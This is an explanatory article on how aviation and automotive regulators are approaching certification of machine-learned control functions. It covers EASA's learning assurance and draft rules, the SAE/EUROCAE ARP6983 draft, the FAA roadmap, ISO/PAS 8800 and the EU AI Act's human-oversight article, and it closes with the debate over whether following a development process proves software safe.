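Conventional aviation practice can give credit for such a design. If only a joint failure of two independent components could cause a catastrophe, the manufacturer may be able to develop one to level A and the other to level C, so a level A monitor might allow a level C learned controller. EASA has so far ruled out most of this approach. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that EASA will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B, and that it grants no reduction merely because such a component belongs to a larger system. A learned elevator controller with a good monitor might therefore be safe but have no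 way to get European approval.

### Requirements and weights

Bezzecchi and his co-authors, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain why learned components don't fit the existing standards. An engineer can point to the lines of conventional software that implement a requirement, but no single weight in a network of 13,000 implements "do not advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is close ahead", because the behaviour comes from all the weights together. A formal proof can show that a small network meets this requirement, but it can't trace the requirement to individual weights.

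Structural coverage also loses its value. A network runs nearly the same code for every input, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. Full coverage of a network therefore shows little more than that the program ran, whereas each extra test of the nose-down rule covered a different part of the logic.

Writing the requirements is difficult too. Engineers specify conventional systems by breaking system requirements down into smaller ones, but EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, notes that this method may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour. The FAA also concludes, on its machine learning page *Technical Discipline*, that traditional design assurance can't be the basis for assuring such systems.

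EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which extends the required evidence to the training process and its data. Developers must show that the data cover the conditions in which the system will operate, keep separate data for testing, and estimate how much worse the model may perform on new inputs. They must also show that the model on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained, because training usually runs on different hardware and software. Compressing a network to fit an avionics processor, for example, may slightly change its outputs.

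Retraining makes configuration control harder. A programmer who corrects one line of code can often show that most of the program is unaffected, but retraining may change every weight. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists updates among the open certification questions.

### Rules in preparation

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and cover systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by 10 September. A second proposal will apply these requirements to individual areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned it for 2026, but it had still not appeared in September.

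A separate technical document, the concept paper, gives applicants guidance until the rules are ready. EASA has already used earlier issues in certification projects, through special conditions written for a particular product. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules, and "advanced automation", where people may be unable to intervene in real time or may not be present. These additions matter for control loops because engineers often train controllers by trial and error, and people can't intervene within a few milliseconds. But Issue 3 is guidance under consultation, so applicants can't yet treat it as a settled way to get approval.

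SAE International and EUROCAE, which write industry standards for aviation, are preparing a joint process standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The first SAE ballot on the draft, in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only models that are trained on labelled examples before delivery and don't change in use, and only up to level C. The committee has left reinforcement learning for a second issue. It aimed to publish the first in June 2026, but a EUROCAE list gives 31 December 2026. Neither organisation seems to have announced publication by early December.

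The first issue won't help the developer of a learned elevator controller, because a failure of that function could be catastrophic and the working group has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

The FAA starts from individual projects. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a strategy, not a set of certification rules. The agency distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after delivery, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting, and plans to begin with learned AI in less critical uses. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, quotes the agency as cautious about learning AI because a system might adapt in a way that weakens its original safety.

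One early project was Collins Aerospace's recommended cruise level function, which uses a small network to suggest an efficient altitude to the pilot. A bad suggestion would cause little harm, so the function needed only level D. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results, and agreed with the FAA on how this evidence could meet the existing requirements. Being a small part of a larger program did not lower the assurance required of the network. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the project provides no evidence about a network that moves a control surface.

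Despite these efforts, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year research project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence, including those for autonomous flight control.

A comparable document for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, was published in December 2024. It extends ISO 26262 and the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, such as a camera failing to recognise a pedestrian in fog. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the AI component, justify their data, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It is a "publicly available specification", which has a lower status than a full ISO standard, and following it is not enough to get a car approved under the UN rules.

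### Alerts before controls

As of early December 2026, no learned function appears to have been certified for closed-loop control in civil aviation. The products closest to approval give information to pilots. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected EASA to first approve a system that warns of runway overruns, then one that detects other aircraft.

Even this step has been slow for PilotEye, a traffic detector from the Swiss company Daedalean. AIN (2025) reported in June 2025 that the company was seeking level C approval from the FAA and EASA. In October, AOPA, the American pilots' association, wrote that regulators had not yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* repeats an EASA manager's statement that a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, but no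 public confirmation seems to have followed.

Regulators have approved new automation inside control loops. In late 2026, Brazil certified an automatic take-off system for Embraer's E195-E2 airliner, which controls pitch and bank once the pilots have set take-off thrust. AVweb's *Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification* reports that the FAA proposed extra conditions because the existing rules were written for manual take-offs. These conditions address, for instance, how far sensor errors could shift the speed at which the nose lifts. Nothing in the announcement suggests that any part of the system is learned.

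Cars are further along in gaining approval for systems with learned components, though in the outer loops. In December 2021, German authorities approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under a UN regulation for automated lane keeping. Drive Pilot steers and brakes in motorway traffic. Such systems normally use trained networks to recognise vehicles and lanes, so learned components already influence approved closed-loop driving. The approval concerns the whole vehicle's behaviour and is not evidence that a network could safely replace the anti-lock controller or the loop that sets brake pressure.

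### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. An overseer must be able to override the output and interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. The necessary measures depend on the system's risk, autonomy and context.

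Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each output. The closest it comes is for remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A designer who adds an approval step to a brake loop to comply with Article 14 has misread it and may have made the car less safe.

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists AI-based safety components of products among the high-risk uses. For one group of these products, its requirements apply directly when the product needs an assessment by an outside body. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to the other group, which includes aircraft and road vehicles, but lawmakers must take it and the other high-risk requirements into account when they write new rules under each sector's law.

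Article 108 makes this connection for aviation. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the Act's high-risk requirements, so the human oversight requirement will reach aircraft manufacturers as an aviation rule. This gives EASA room to adapt the requirement to aircraft. A stop button can't bring an airliner in flight to a safe halt, but a pilot may be able to switch off a learned function while conventional software keeps the aircraft stable. EASA also warned the Asia-Pacific regulators that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. The operator of the Uber test car had the authority to intervene but received no alert when the software detected an emergency.

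The Act was originally meant to apply directly to machinery. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the National Law Review, reports that the amendments known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. They postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Under the May 2026 political agreement behind the amendments, machinery also moves towards the aviation model, and the Commission will add the AI requirements through machinery law. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, already requires an outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. An ordinary drive with conventional safe torque off contains no such component.

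### Does following the process make software safe?

Most of these standards prescribe the work developers must do, and critics object that doing the work doesn't prove the product safe. A committee of the US National Research Council argued in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) that developers should state what a system must do and give direct evidence that it does it, because following a process can't replace such evidence. There was already some reason for doubt in 2001, when German and Mooney reported that an analysis of the software in the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, had found little difference in error rates between programs developed to levels A and B.

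Software can meet every objective for its assigned level and still be dangerous if that level was based on a wrong assumption about how people would respond. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would correct it.

Supporters of DO-178C reply that it works in practice. The computer scientist John Rushby argued this in *New Challenges in Certification for Aircraft Software* (2011), though he acknowledged that nobody knows quite why it works. Airliners have depended on flight-critical software since the 1980s, and it is very hard to find a fatal accident in which that software failed to meet its requirements. MCAS and the Qantas A330's faulty algorithm largely did what their designers had specified. The record suggests that the process is good at turning requirements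 into code but much weaker at finding wrong requirements.

The record can't confirm the target failure rate, however. Jet airliners fly very roughly 60 million hours a year, so the whole fleet would need about 50 years to accumulate the required 3 billion failure-free hours, and the aircraft don't all run the same program. The record also reflects trained pilots, redundant channels and cautious designs, so not all of the credit belongs to the 71 objectives.

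This reply is of little use for learned controllers, because they have almost no service record in certified control loops and their requirements are the part engineers find hardest to write down. The FAA has raised a similar concern about the joint SAE and EUROCAE draft, which it thinks focuses more on the development process than on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to measure the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data cover the permitted inputs.
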